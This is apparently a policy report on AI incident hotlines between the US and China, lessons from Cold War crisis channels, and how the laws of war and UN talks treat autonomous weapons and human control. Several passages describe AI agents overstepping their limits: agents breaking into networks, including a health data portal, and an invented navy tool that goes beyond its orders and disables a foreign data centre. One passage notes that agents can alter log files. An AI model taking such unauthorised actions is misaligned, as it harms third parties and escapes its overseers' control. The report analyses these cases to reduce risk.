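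The next exchange was due in November, but it is unclear whether it took place. By 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). United Daily News, a Taiwanese outlet, reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November. Neither government appears to have said that the meeting took place or published a result from it.

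Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, in a meeting of about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Bessent, who sat beside Trump, later described an understanding that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement. The summit may have loosely met the November deadline, but it produced no published rules for the channel.

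Several experts had told VOA that even comparing recent incidents and each side's view of the risks would count as progress in November. The two governments may have done this privately, which would fit China's usual practice, but outsiders cannot tell.

Trump and Xi will probably meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi plans to come (АиФ, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the United States had cut back the G20's own agenda, so the two leaders should have time to talk. Chip exports, critical minerals and the end of the trade truce will probably take up most of that time. Neither government appears to have promised anything on AI for Miami. The most useful outcome would be procedural, such as naming an office on each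 side and setting a date for the first test message.

### From a malfunction to a message

For a channel to work, several steps must happen in order, most of them before either government contacts the other. The table shows how much the two governments have made public about each step.

| Step | What would have to happen | Public position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A company or military unit notices that its system has acted outside its orders | No joint standard |
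| Domestic reporting | The company or unit tells its own government quickly | No joint standard |
| Threshold | Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report abroad | "Serious" incidents, with no definition |
| Contact | A duty office sends a notice to a counterpart that is always open | No named offices |
| Message | The notice explains what happened, what is still unknown and what the sender has done | No agreed format |
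| Response | The receiver acknowledges the notice, checks it and informs commanders | No agreed duties |

A government cannot warn a rival about an accident it has not heard of, and the AI companies were slow to notice or act on several of the break-ins of 2026. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules only partly do this. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Chinese rules from 2025 generally give network operators one to four hours to report serious cyber incidents. Legislators in neither place designed these rules for warning a foreign government, and 15 days would be too long to be useful in a military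 crisis.

It also matters how serious an incident must be to trigger a notice. Triolo expects that an AI agent's unauthorised access to a website or other online resource in either country would be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. When an OpenAI agent entered an Australian health data portal, OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records, EconoTimes reports. If the portal had been Chinese, the incident would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

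A low threshold for reporting incidents would give the staff regular practice, and the occasional urgent message would come from people they already knew. But it would expose many embarrassing failures to a competitor. With a high threshold, the first real message might arrive in the middle of a crisis, after years of silence. A sensible compromise might be to have technical staff exchange routine notices and to use a faster procedure for dangerous incidents. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

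Bessent has spoken of each government reporting incidents involving "its" models, which leaves out some cases. In 2024 Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, published a scenario in which China learns that an AI system from a third country's laboratory is gathering money and trying to enter critical infrastructure. China might want to warn the United States even though the model belongs to neither country. Ownership is unclear when criminals carry out an attack using a freely available Chinese model on computers in another country. The Chinese government may not know about the attack, and would not want to accept responsibility for it.

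Deciding who should call is harder because the two governments assign responsibility for AI differently. AsiaOne reports that the arms control department of China's foreign ministry handles AI, while Washington divides the work among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and others. Triolo suggests placing technical staff in AI safety institutes or new regulators. They could judge whether a company's explanation made sense, but they would also need a fast way to reach military commanders.

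The receiver's duties have attracted the least attention. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond to a notice, so a technical fault could still look like an attack. A modest rule would require the receiver to acknowledge every notice within half an hour and show it to the commanders concerned before they act. The receiver would not have to accept the explanation or give up any right to respond.

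### A scenario

Suppose the US Navy uses an autonomous tool to defend a supply network. The tool is allowed to block hostile traffic but not to access foreign computers. It traces an intrusion to a server in Fujian, the Chinese province facing Taiwan, and disables the whole data centre that houses it. Criminals had hijacked the server, and the data centre also carries messages for a Chinese missile unit. The table compares two invented versions of the next two days.

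| Time since the disruption | Without a channel | With a working channel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Chinese technicians trace the disruption to an American military address | The same |
| 1 hour | The Chinese commander reports an American attack and sends missile launchers out of their base | The launchers still leave. An American duty officer sees the tool's log and sends a notice with the time, the addresses and a statement that nobody ordered the action and the tool is now off |
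| 3 hours | American satellites detect the launchers, and US forces in the region go on higher alert | Chinese technicians confirm that the activity has stopped. American commanders know why the launchers moved and do not raise their own alert |
| 12 hours | American engineers find the fault, and diplomats look for someone in Beijing who will take a call | The Americans answer questions about whether the same tool is running elsewhere |
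| 2 days | Both sides still have forces on alert, and each blames the other | China protests loudly, but the launchers are back in their base |

The channel's main benefit is that the Americans do not treat the launchers as unprovoked Chinese preparation for war. It does not prevent the initial accident or even the first Chinese reaction. If the tool kept no log, or the duty officer needed a lawyer and three admirals to approve the notice, the two columns would be nearly the same for the first 12 hours.

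If the Chinese network also had an automated defence, the two tools might attack and counterattack within seconds. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University describes an exchange like this in the proposals reported by AsiaOne. No duty officer could interrupt it, but a message could still help the governments understand the damage afterwards and decide not to add to it.

### Would the other side believe the message?

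A deliberate attacker might also claim that its tool had malfunctioned. Suppose that China at first thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. It expects that the United States would report a real accident 90% of the time, but would send the same message as a cover story in 60% of attacks. After receiving a message, China should put the chance of an accident at

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

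The message has raised the chance of an accident only from 50% to 60%. If the two countries agreed that a notice must identify the tool's addresses and that the sender must switch the tool off while the receiver watches, an attacker would rarely want to comply, so China would expect a proper notice in only 10% of attacks. The chance of an accident after a proper notice would then be 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%.

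This works best while an operation is still going on, because a real attacker would lose something by stopping it. An attacker who had already destroyed the target could switch off the tool and lose nothing. The sender also has to reveal a little about its defences, which the navy that built the tool may refuse to do. Triolo told VOA that whether the channel survived tense periods would depend on how it protected sensitive information.

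The channel also makes silence evidence against an accident. With the same numbers, the estimated chance of an accident falls from 50% to 10% if no proper notice arrives. That estimate would be badly wrong if the Americans had not noticed the malfunction. Each government would therefore need to know how quickly the other usually detects malfunctions, which it could learn if the two routinely exchanged reports of minor incidents.

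### What earlier lines achieved

The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow was a text link, which gave both sides time to think and left less room for mistakes in translation. Operators tested it every hour. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel called a mistake, and US aircraft carriers launched planes towards the ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes were going to help the *Liberty*, not to join the war. His message explained an ambiguous military movement before Moscow could misread it, which is close to what an AI incident channel would have to do.

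The hotline let the United States and the Soviet Union talk, but it did not stop them from alarming each other. The United States used it again during the war of October 1973, according to War on the Rocks. That month the United States also put its forces on a higher nuclear alert after the Soviet leader threatened to act alone in the Middle East.

For years, American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other at sea, sometimes colliding. In 1972 the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required their navies to keep their distance, use agreed signals, and avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other's ships. Naval officers from both sides also met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had damaged almost every other part of the relationship.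 The agreement did not prevent deliberate acts. In 1988, two Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea to challenge their right to sail there.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987, may be the best model for AI. Duty officers in Washington and Moscow exchange standard messages around the clock, mostly routine notices such as warnings of missile tests. In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centres' role to cyber incidents. In one prominent case, according to War on the Rocks, President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election. Hackers had already stolen and released thousands of emails, so the warning came too late to prevent much of the harm. It may have discouraged further interference, but nobody can be sure.

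### The calls that China refused

The United States and China have had a telephone line between their defence ministries since 2008. On 4 February 2023, shortly after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The line was working, but China refused the call. Its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

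Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the problem is more than one angry decision. In a January 2026 article that AsiaOne quotes, Freeman says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders agree on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Junior officers cannot take the initiative. In the scenario above, the American notice would arrive after an hour, but a Chinese reply might come on the third day.

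Other evidence is slightly more encouraging. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024), the expert Zhao argues that China typically prefers private, direct channels when it is worried about escalation, and turns to intermediaries if it has no such channel. Beijing may have refused Austin's call partly because it did not think the balloon would lead to war and had little to gain from discussing it. It could behave differently if an American AI agent were inside its nuclear command network. But even then, its leaders might want a day to decide what to say, and commanders might not wait that long.

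The channel could avoid some of the delay by using written notices instead of telephone calls between ministers. A call requires both ministers to agree to talk, while a notice only needs a duty officer to receive it, confirm its arrival and pass it on. If China gave its duty officers standing permission to do this, the information could reach commanders long before the leaders had agreed on an answer. The United States could also send a notice without asking for a conversation, so Beijing would have less reason to see accepting it as a political favour.

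Chinese and American officers have met regularly since 1998 under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent AI dialogue based partly on that experience. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in them. A related proposal, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, recommends a light but formal notification system and considers it fairly achievable. However, China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024.

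### Why ships were easier

Navies own their warships and know roughly where they are, while companies build most advanced AI and may not notice at first what their agents are doing. A collision at sea leaves two damaged ships and hundreds of witnesses, but the only evidence of an AI incident may be a few log files, which an agent can alter. The owner of an AI system may therefore need days to learn what a captain would know five minutes after a collision.

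Secrecy is also harder to manage with AI incidents than with naval ones. An admiral could admit that a destroyer had sailed too close without revealing how its weapons worked, but explaining why an AI tool misread a network might show an enemy how to fool it again. A government can avoid some of this risk by describing in its notice what the system did and leaving out why.

AI could be easier to manage than sailors in one respect. In the 1970s, navies had to teach good conduct to thousands of officers, who could still break the rules out of anger or to impress their crews. Programmers could write some of that conduct into the software of every uncrewed vessel in a fleet. That would remove those motives, though the software might still misapply a rule or fail in some other way.

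### An agreement on autonomous incidents

In 2021, Michael Horowitz and the American analyst Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement modeled on the 1972 agreement. It would cover military systems that operate with little human direction, especially in the air and at sea. Governments would agree on how such systems should behave near one another and how to communicate about problems. One aim was to reduce doubt about whether a person had intended a machine's actions.

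An agreement on how autonomous boats behave could help in a strait where one navy's boats aim targeting radar at foreign vessels and the other navy's boats respond with jamming. A ban on aiming targeting radar at another navy's boats in peacetime would prevent the first step. Alternatively, each navy could announce a distance inside which its boats will defend themselves. Programmers build such rules into the boats beforehand, so the rules work at machine speed, whereas a message between capitals would arrive after the shooting.

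A navy would still have to trust that its rival had programmed its systems to follow the rules. It could check some of the rules by watching whether the rival's boats kept their distance, and repeated violations would be a useful warning. It could not observe compliance with rules about cyber tools, so an autonomous incidents agreement is more promising for boats and aircraft than for software that defends a data centre.

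### The Brookings-Tsinghua proposals

The most developed proposals for cyber tools come from a Track II dialogue, a series of unofficial talks between experts who inform their governments. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run it since 2019. Two participants, Sisson and Jiang, published their ideas in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit. Each wrote from their own country's perspective.

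Sisson argues that only people should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command network or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, as well as protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of meaningful human control and a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. According to AsiaOne, a government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option is valuable because the government will often not know in the first hour what happened.

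Sisson's rule might have prevented the accident in Fujian if the data centre counted as strategically important and the rule also covered defensive tools that act on foreign computers. The Navy's tool would then have needed approval from an officer, who might have seen that the target was a whole data centre and refused. Waiting for approval would slow the defence, which matters little against criminals but might matter a great deal against a fast military attack. Governments would also argue about where defence ends, since a tool that disables a foreign server to stop an intrusion is both defending and attacking.

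Both proposals cover machines that attack nuclear command networks without a human order, but neither would forbid a person from ordering such an attack. This overlap is useful because neither government gains if its own software attacks these networks without an order. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

Jiang's military hotline would also cover failures of autonomous military systems, which the September channel may not. Bessent's remarks concern incidents with AI models, and the people who run the dialogue deal mainly with trade. If an autonomous military system fails, the most useful contact is probably a duty officer at the headquarters responsible for it. The planned memorandum between the two militaries could include such a line at little extra cost, provided that its staff and those running the civilian channel share information. Otherwise the Pentagon might tell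 Beijing an operation was an accident while the Treasury was still denying it had happened.

### Russia, India and Pakistan

Washington and Moscow would not need a new line for AI, because their 2013 arrangement covers cyber incidents, including an AI agent breaking into a Russian network. The link between their risk reduction centres has survived the war in Ukraine. Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement in 2023, as War on the Rocks notes, but in November 2024 it used the centres to warn the United States shortly before it fired a new type of missile at Ukraine.

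A bigger problem is that Russia often uses forces it can disown. In February 2018, American officers in Syria used a military line to ask Russian officers about an armed column advancing on their position. The Russians replied that the fighters were not theirs. American aircraft then killed many of the fighters, including Russian mercenaries. The line worked, but Russia preferred denial to saving its own citizens. It might also deny responsibility if a hacking group it tolerated lost control of an AI agent. A channel with Russia is therefore feasible and could help with malfunctions of regular military systems, but the United States should expect little from it in cyberspace.

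The officers who direct military operations in India and Pakistan have also had a hotline since 1971, and in May 2025 they used it to agree to end four days of fighting. A 2007 agreement requires each country to tell the other immediately about an accident involving nuclear weapons. Yet when India accidentally launched a missile in 2022, it took two days to admit it publicly. The agreement arguably did not apply because the missile was unarmed, but an officer could still have used the hotline.

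The obvious step for India and Pakistan is to extend their 2007 agreement to any missile, drone or other autonomous system that crosses the border by mistake, with a fixed time limit for the first notice, which could be a single sentence. A missile can cross between them in a few minutes, so even a notice sent within an hour would often arrive too late to influence the first response. A one-hour limit would still have given Pakistan an explanation about two days sooner in 2022, and a deadline would make it harder for a nervous government to wait until it had finished its own inquiry.

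## How much common ground do the laws of war and human responsibility offer?

The laws of war already bind the United States, China, Russia and India, regardless of which military AI frameworks they have declined to endorse. In September 2026 all four also accepted a UN text on autonomous weapons that builds on those laws. This gives rivals some shared law to start from, but they disagree about what the same duties require when a machine is involved, and outsiders can rarely tell whether an officer weighed a strike before approving it.

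### Duties that need no endorsement

International humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict, governs how armed forces fight. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. China and Russia have joined the Protocol, but the United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and Türkiye have not. These five are still bound by customary law, which consists of what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it, and which covers most of what the Protocol covers.

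Distinction means attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to check a target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong. States must also review new weapons before using them. A state is responsible for violations by its forces, and commanders are responsible for crimes they ordered or failed to prevent or punish.

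| Duty | Main treaty source | Also customary law? | What states and lawyers dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Additional Protocol I, Articles 48 to 52 | Yes | How sure an attacker must be |
| Proportionality | Additional Protocol I, Articles 51 and 57 | Yes | How to compare civilian deaths with military gain |
| Precautions in attack | Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Yes | What is feasible in the time available |
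| Review of new weapons | Additional Protocol I, Article 36 | Unsettled | Whether it binds states outside the Protocol |
| State responsibility | Hague Convention IV of 1907, Article 3; Additional Protocol I, Article 91 | Yes | Whether a reasonable mistake is a violation |
| Command responsibility | Additional Protocol I, Articles 86 and 87; Rome Statute, Article 28 | Yes | What a commander should have known |

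The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel have not joined the International Criminal Court, which the Rome Statute created. The United States has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s, but mainly under its own policy.

These differences matter in negotiations. On 4 September 2026, Türkiye told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that it did not regard everything in the draft as settled customary law and would review weapons under its own obligations, according to an automatic UN transcript. A day earlier, the American delegate had said that the text must correctly state which principles are law because states belong to different treaties, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

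Joining a treaty does not guarantee good conduct either. Russia is a party to the Protocol, but UN investigators have found that its forces committed war crimes by hunting civilians with drones in southern Ukraine.

### Ninety seconds to approve a strike

Suppose an army uses software that combines phone signals, drone video and informers' reports to propose targets. The software identifies a house as an enemy command post with 92% confidence and estimates that four civilians are nearby. An officer has ninety seconds to approve or reject a strike. The phone data are two days old, and since then the fighters have left and a family of seven has moved in.

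| Duty | Officer | Commander | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Decide whether the evidence really points to a command post | Stop using the software for targets it often gets wrong | Measure its errors and tell its users |
| Proportionality | Judge whether the command post is worth the expected deaths | Explain how much such targets matter to the operation | Check how the software estimates civilian numbers |
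| Precautions | Ask how old the data are, and reject the strike if there is no time to find out | Allow more time and a second source unless waiting would lose the target | Show the age of the data on the screen and provide a way to cancel |
| Review of new weapons | No separate duty | Keep to the uses that the review approved | Test the software together with the officers who will use it |
| Responsibility | Refuse a clearly unlawful order | Investigate and punish crimes | Keep records and make amends for violations |

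The law sets no minimum time and no confidence score. Even if the 92% is accurate, about one in twelve such houses would be the wrong one. Ninety seconds may be reasonable for a rocket launcher that is about to fire, but is hard to justify for a house that will still be there in an hour.

A state may never review software that only recommends targets, because Article 36 requires review of a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" and lawyers disagree about whether such software is one. An army could buy it as ordinary office software and skip the review.

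A high volume of targets makes the officer's task harder. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, repeats reports that Israeli officers in Gaza often spent only twenty seconds on each target from a system called Lavender, which had a reported error rate of 10%. The Israeli military has disputed such accounts and says analysts check each target independently.

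An officer who spends twenty seconds on each target could approve 200 in 67 minutes, and at a 10 percent error rate about 20 of them would be wrong. Spending ten minutes on each would take more than 33 hours, which would require five officers working eight-hour shifts. So the most important precaution may be to assign enough officers, a decision that the officer at the screen cannot make.

### Who answers for the mistake?

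If the officer approves the strike and the family dies, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible. The officer thought the house was a command post, and war crimes generally require intent or something close to it. Commanders answer for crimes by the people under them, but the officer may not have committed one. The programmers may work for a private company and know nothing about the house.

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty, but only if the law was violated. The law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time. If an officer reasonably trusted targeting software and civilians died, the state can argue that the deaths were a lawful mistake. Software could make such mistakes easier to excuse because it supplies a plausible reason for every strike.

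The gap in responsibility is smaller if investigators first examine the ninety seconds allowed for the decision. If the strike on the house could have waited, the commander could feasibly have allowed time for a second check. In that case the army broke its duty to take precautions, and the state is responsible even if no court convicts anyone.

Campaigners consider such gaps a reason for new law. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control, meaning that a person has the time, information and power to refuse or stop an action. The United States, as the Lieber Institute describes its position, answers that responsibility always stays with the commanders, the operators and those who design or approve a system. That identifies who should answer for the family's deaths, but it doesn't help much if each of them acted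 reasonably on what the previous person had provided.

### What each government would forbid

China defined unacceptable autonomous weapons in a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, building on a list from 2018. Such a weapon has the means to kill, operates without human control for its entire mission, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of the circumstances or target, and learns by itself to do things that people did not expect. The definition is usually read as requiring all five features.

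China would consider an autonomous weapon unacceptable only if it had all five features on China's list, so any weapon with a reliable recall button would be excluded. There may be no weapons that meet this definition, because armies have little use for a weapon they can neither stop nor aim, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate ones. China accepts other autonomous weapons if they stay under human control and comply with the laws of war.

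The American standard is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. Its 2023 update, which the Lieber Institute still treated as current in May 2026, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every target. The appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. A system that shoots down drones approaching a ship, for example, may need less human input than an attack drone circling over a city.

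At a UN meeting in September 2026, Russia repeated that existing law is enough and that each state should choose its own form of human control, according to the transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. India told the same meeting that rules should not stigmatise new technology and must allow for countries' different security situations. Bruun and colleagues report that India has also questioned whether a duty of human control would apply when engineers design a weapon or only when soldiers use it.

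The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants two binding limits that go beyond existing law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a machine may fail to recognise that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. It also proposes limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The status of other objects can change. For example, a civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning, but it may be full of civilians again by the afternoon.

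The next table applies these positions to a drone that searches a five-kilometre square for an hour and attacks without further approval, though its operators can recall it at any time. The entries are interpretations, since no government has ruled on this drone.

| Position | If it attacks any tank | If it attacks anyone carrying a rifle |
|---|---|---|
| China | Acceptable if it can obey the laws of war | The same |
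| United States | Possible after review by senior officials | Possible, but harder to justify |
| Russia | Each state decides under existing law | The same |
| India | Probably acceptable under existing law | Unclear |
| ICRC | Acceptable with limits on time, area and number of attacks | Banned |

The four governments would all probably allow the first drone, and none clearly rules out the second. They disagree about why a person needs to be involved. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argue that the laws of war already implicitly require human control and judgement, Bruun and colleagues write, while the United States regards human control and judgement as useful guidance on how to comply with those laws. If Austria is right, an army that removes the officer from the process may already be breaking the law, whereas on the American view it only has to show that the resulting attacks are lawful.

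### The text everyone accepted

The expert group (GGE on LAWS) of the CCW, the UN's convention on conventional weapons, has led the talks on autonomous weapons since 2017. Any of the convention's 128 members can block a result. From 2024 to 2026 the group worked on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The December 2025 version, the *Rolling text* (2025), collected wording that members had provisionally agreed on.

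That draft prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. States were to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and to make sure they could deactivate the weapon in time. The weapon was not to change its mission significantly through machine learning. States were also to investigate possible violations.

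The group adopted its final report on the night of 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened it. The final report omits the draft's references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable systems. It covers only humanitarian law, whereas the draft covered international law in general. The chair had already removed a paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. Some governments rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing duties.

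The report kept a description of autonomous weapons, a ban on those that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and a statement that compliance requires human control and judgement. This was a shift for the United States. According to the Lieber Institute, its delegation had refused the term "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". In September the delegation praised the paragraphs on control and judgement as a critical advance. But Türkiye said it joined the consensus on the understanding that these words created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

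The description depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its makers intended. Before the report was final, the chair explained that the description covers drones sent to find and attack any tank in a valley, because the drones choose the targets, but not drones sent to destroy a particular group of tanks that officers have already spotted and chosen.

The term "autonomous weapon" does not seem to cover software that proposes a house as a target if an officer approves each strike. An army could therefore stay outside any future rules on autonomous weapons by keeping an officer who approves every proposed strike within twenty seconds, though the general laws of war would still apply.

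### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW review conference in Geneva was to decide in November what to do with the September report. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee had called for negotiations a month earlier.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty. At first, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, every important part of the plan was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the proposal became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, and later an "instrument" with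 both binding and non-binding parts.

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the draft text. Early on Saturday morning, "elaborate" replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed. The members agreed to spend two years elaborating an instrument by consensus. The expert group can recommend that the instrument become a binding protocol, but any member, including Russia and the United States, can block that.

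Accounts differ on how far the United States shares the blame for the talks ending without a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the plan for binding rules. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, reports that diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but thought the American delegates were looking for a compromise. The American and Russian governments may have wanted a similar result, but only Russia was willing to hold up the conference to get it.

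The same summary lists China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one, and Britain and France among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. France had said in September that it could accept negotiations, so it may have been more flexible than the summary suggests. Still, a country's record on the frameworks does not reliably predict its position on binding law, since Britain and France have endorsed every summit document and China declined to endorse the last two. China may give up little by being open to a protocol, because one based on its own five features would forbid almost nothing.

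UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because the conference kept all the major military powers in the same process but gave them two more years without having to accept anything.

### Is law the easiest common ground?

The September report is the best evidence that the laws of war and human responsibility offer common ground. Russia, China, India and the United States all accepted it, although they have never all endorsed the same framework on military AI. None of them had to accept a new authority or a rival's principles, because the report starts from duties they already recognised.

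They may also have agreed because they share an interest in narrow rules. Bruun and colleagues record that during the drafting, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons, while most states wanted to delete it to widen the scope. Rivals can easily agree on narrow rules, but such rules do little to limit what any of them can deploy.

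Agreement on the law also does not settle what happened in a particular attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how much a person was involved. In the example of the house, an investigator would need the software's logs, the officer's screen and the commander's orders, all of which are secret. Additional Protocol I provides for an international fact-finding commission, but the United States, India and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, China has never accepted the commission's standing authority to investigate, and Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019. Each side can therefore accuse the other of letting machines kill, and neither can prove its innocence without revealing how it selects targets.

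A more basic problem for strategic stability is that an attack can obey all the laws of war and still start a nuclear crisis, because those laws mainly protect civilians and other people who are not fighting. For example, a radar that guides air defences is a lawful target even if it also watches for nuclear missiles. An officer who destroys it without harming civilians may have followed every duty in the tables above. The laws also barely cover false alarms in peacetime, since they mostly apply once fighting has begun.

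Defenders of the legal approach can reply that every law leaves room for argument about particular cases. Courts and armies have argued about proportionality for decades, yet the rule still gives military lawyers a reason to stop some attacks. Commanders also have selfish reasons to follow the law, because a weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer may not recognise its own side's troops either. The duty to take precautions also applies to the two examples that seem to escape the rules, software that only recommends and an officer who only approves.

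This reply is convincing about civilians but does less to answer a rival's fears, because the rival mostly cannot see the precautions that would reassure it. The Lieber Institute article suggests firmer safeguards, such as a minimum procedure for reviewing each target and stricter control for high-risk functions. Without them, it warns, the flexible American standard could become a formality in a long war. A minimum procedure would also be easier to explain to another government than "appropriate" judgement, since it could state how many sources an officer must check.

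The United States and India have both proposed discussions that could make these precautions a little more visible. In September the American delegation proposed voluntary exchanges, as a confidence-building measure, on how states carry out their legal duties with autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations transcript. India wanted the expert group to become a place where governments compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. Without revealing its software or test results, an army could explain in such a meeting how it tests whether officers reject bad recommendations, for example by adding false targets to an exercise.

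## How far can agreed wording restrain a competitor?

On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and, by the American account, agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has published a text, and China's account does not mention military decisions. Each country can interpret such wording to suit the weapons it already plans to build, and neither can check what the other does. The closest precedent, a 2015 understanding on commercial hacking, may have helped restrain China for about two years, but outsiders could see some of that hacking. Agreed wording about human control therefore does little to limit a rival's weapons, though it may help after an accident and give cautious officials something to cite.

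### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the understanding on CNBC the next day. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), quotes two versions from that interview. In the first, people must "always be involved" in "any military decisions" by SI (super intelligence, the administration's name for AI), and SI must not act on its own in "major military actions". In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

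The Chinese account is more general. Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, but presented this as his own proposal. In the same report, it used the words "the two sides agreed" only for an action plan on the wider relationship. Trump announced the "joint guardrails" on 20 November without any detail on what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

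| | Bessent's first version | Bessent's second version | Trump | China's readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose view it is | Trump's and Xi's | "Both sides" | Trump's and Xi's | Xi's |
| What it covers | "Any military decisions" and "major military actions" | The launch of a "major military operation" | SI in general | AI in general |
| What people must do | "Always be involved" | Be "involved" | Not stated | Keep AI "under human control" |
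| What it rules out | Autonomous AI in major actions | A launch with no person involved | Nothing specific | AI outside human control |

A written American account might have settled the differences. On 20 November the White House published a fact sheet on the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026), but VOA reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. Bessent was in the meeting, so he probably did not invent the understanding, but he may have made a general remark by Xi sound like a commitment.

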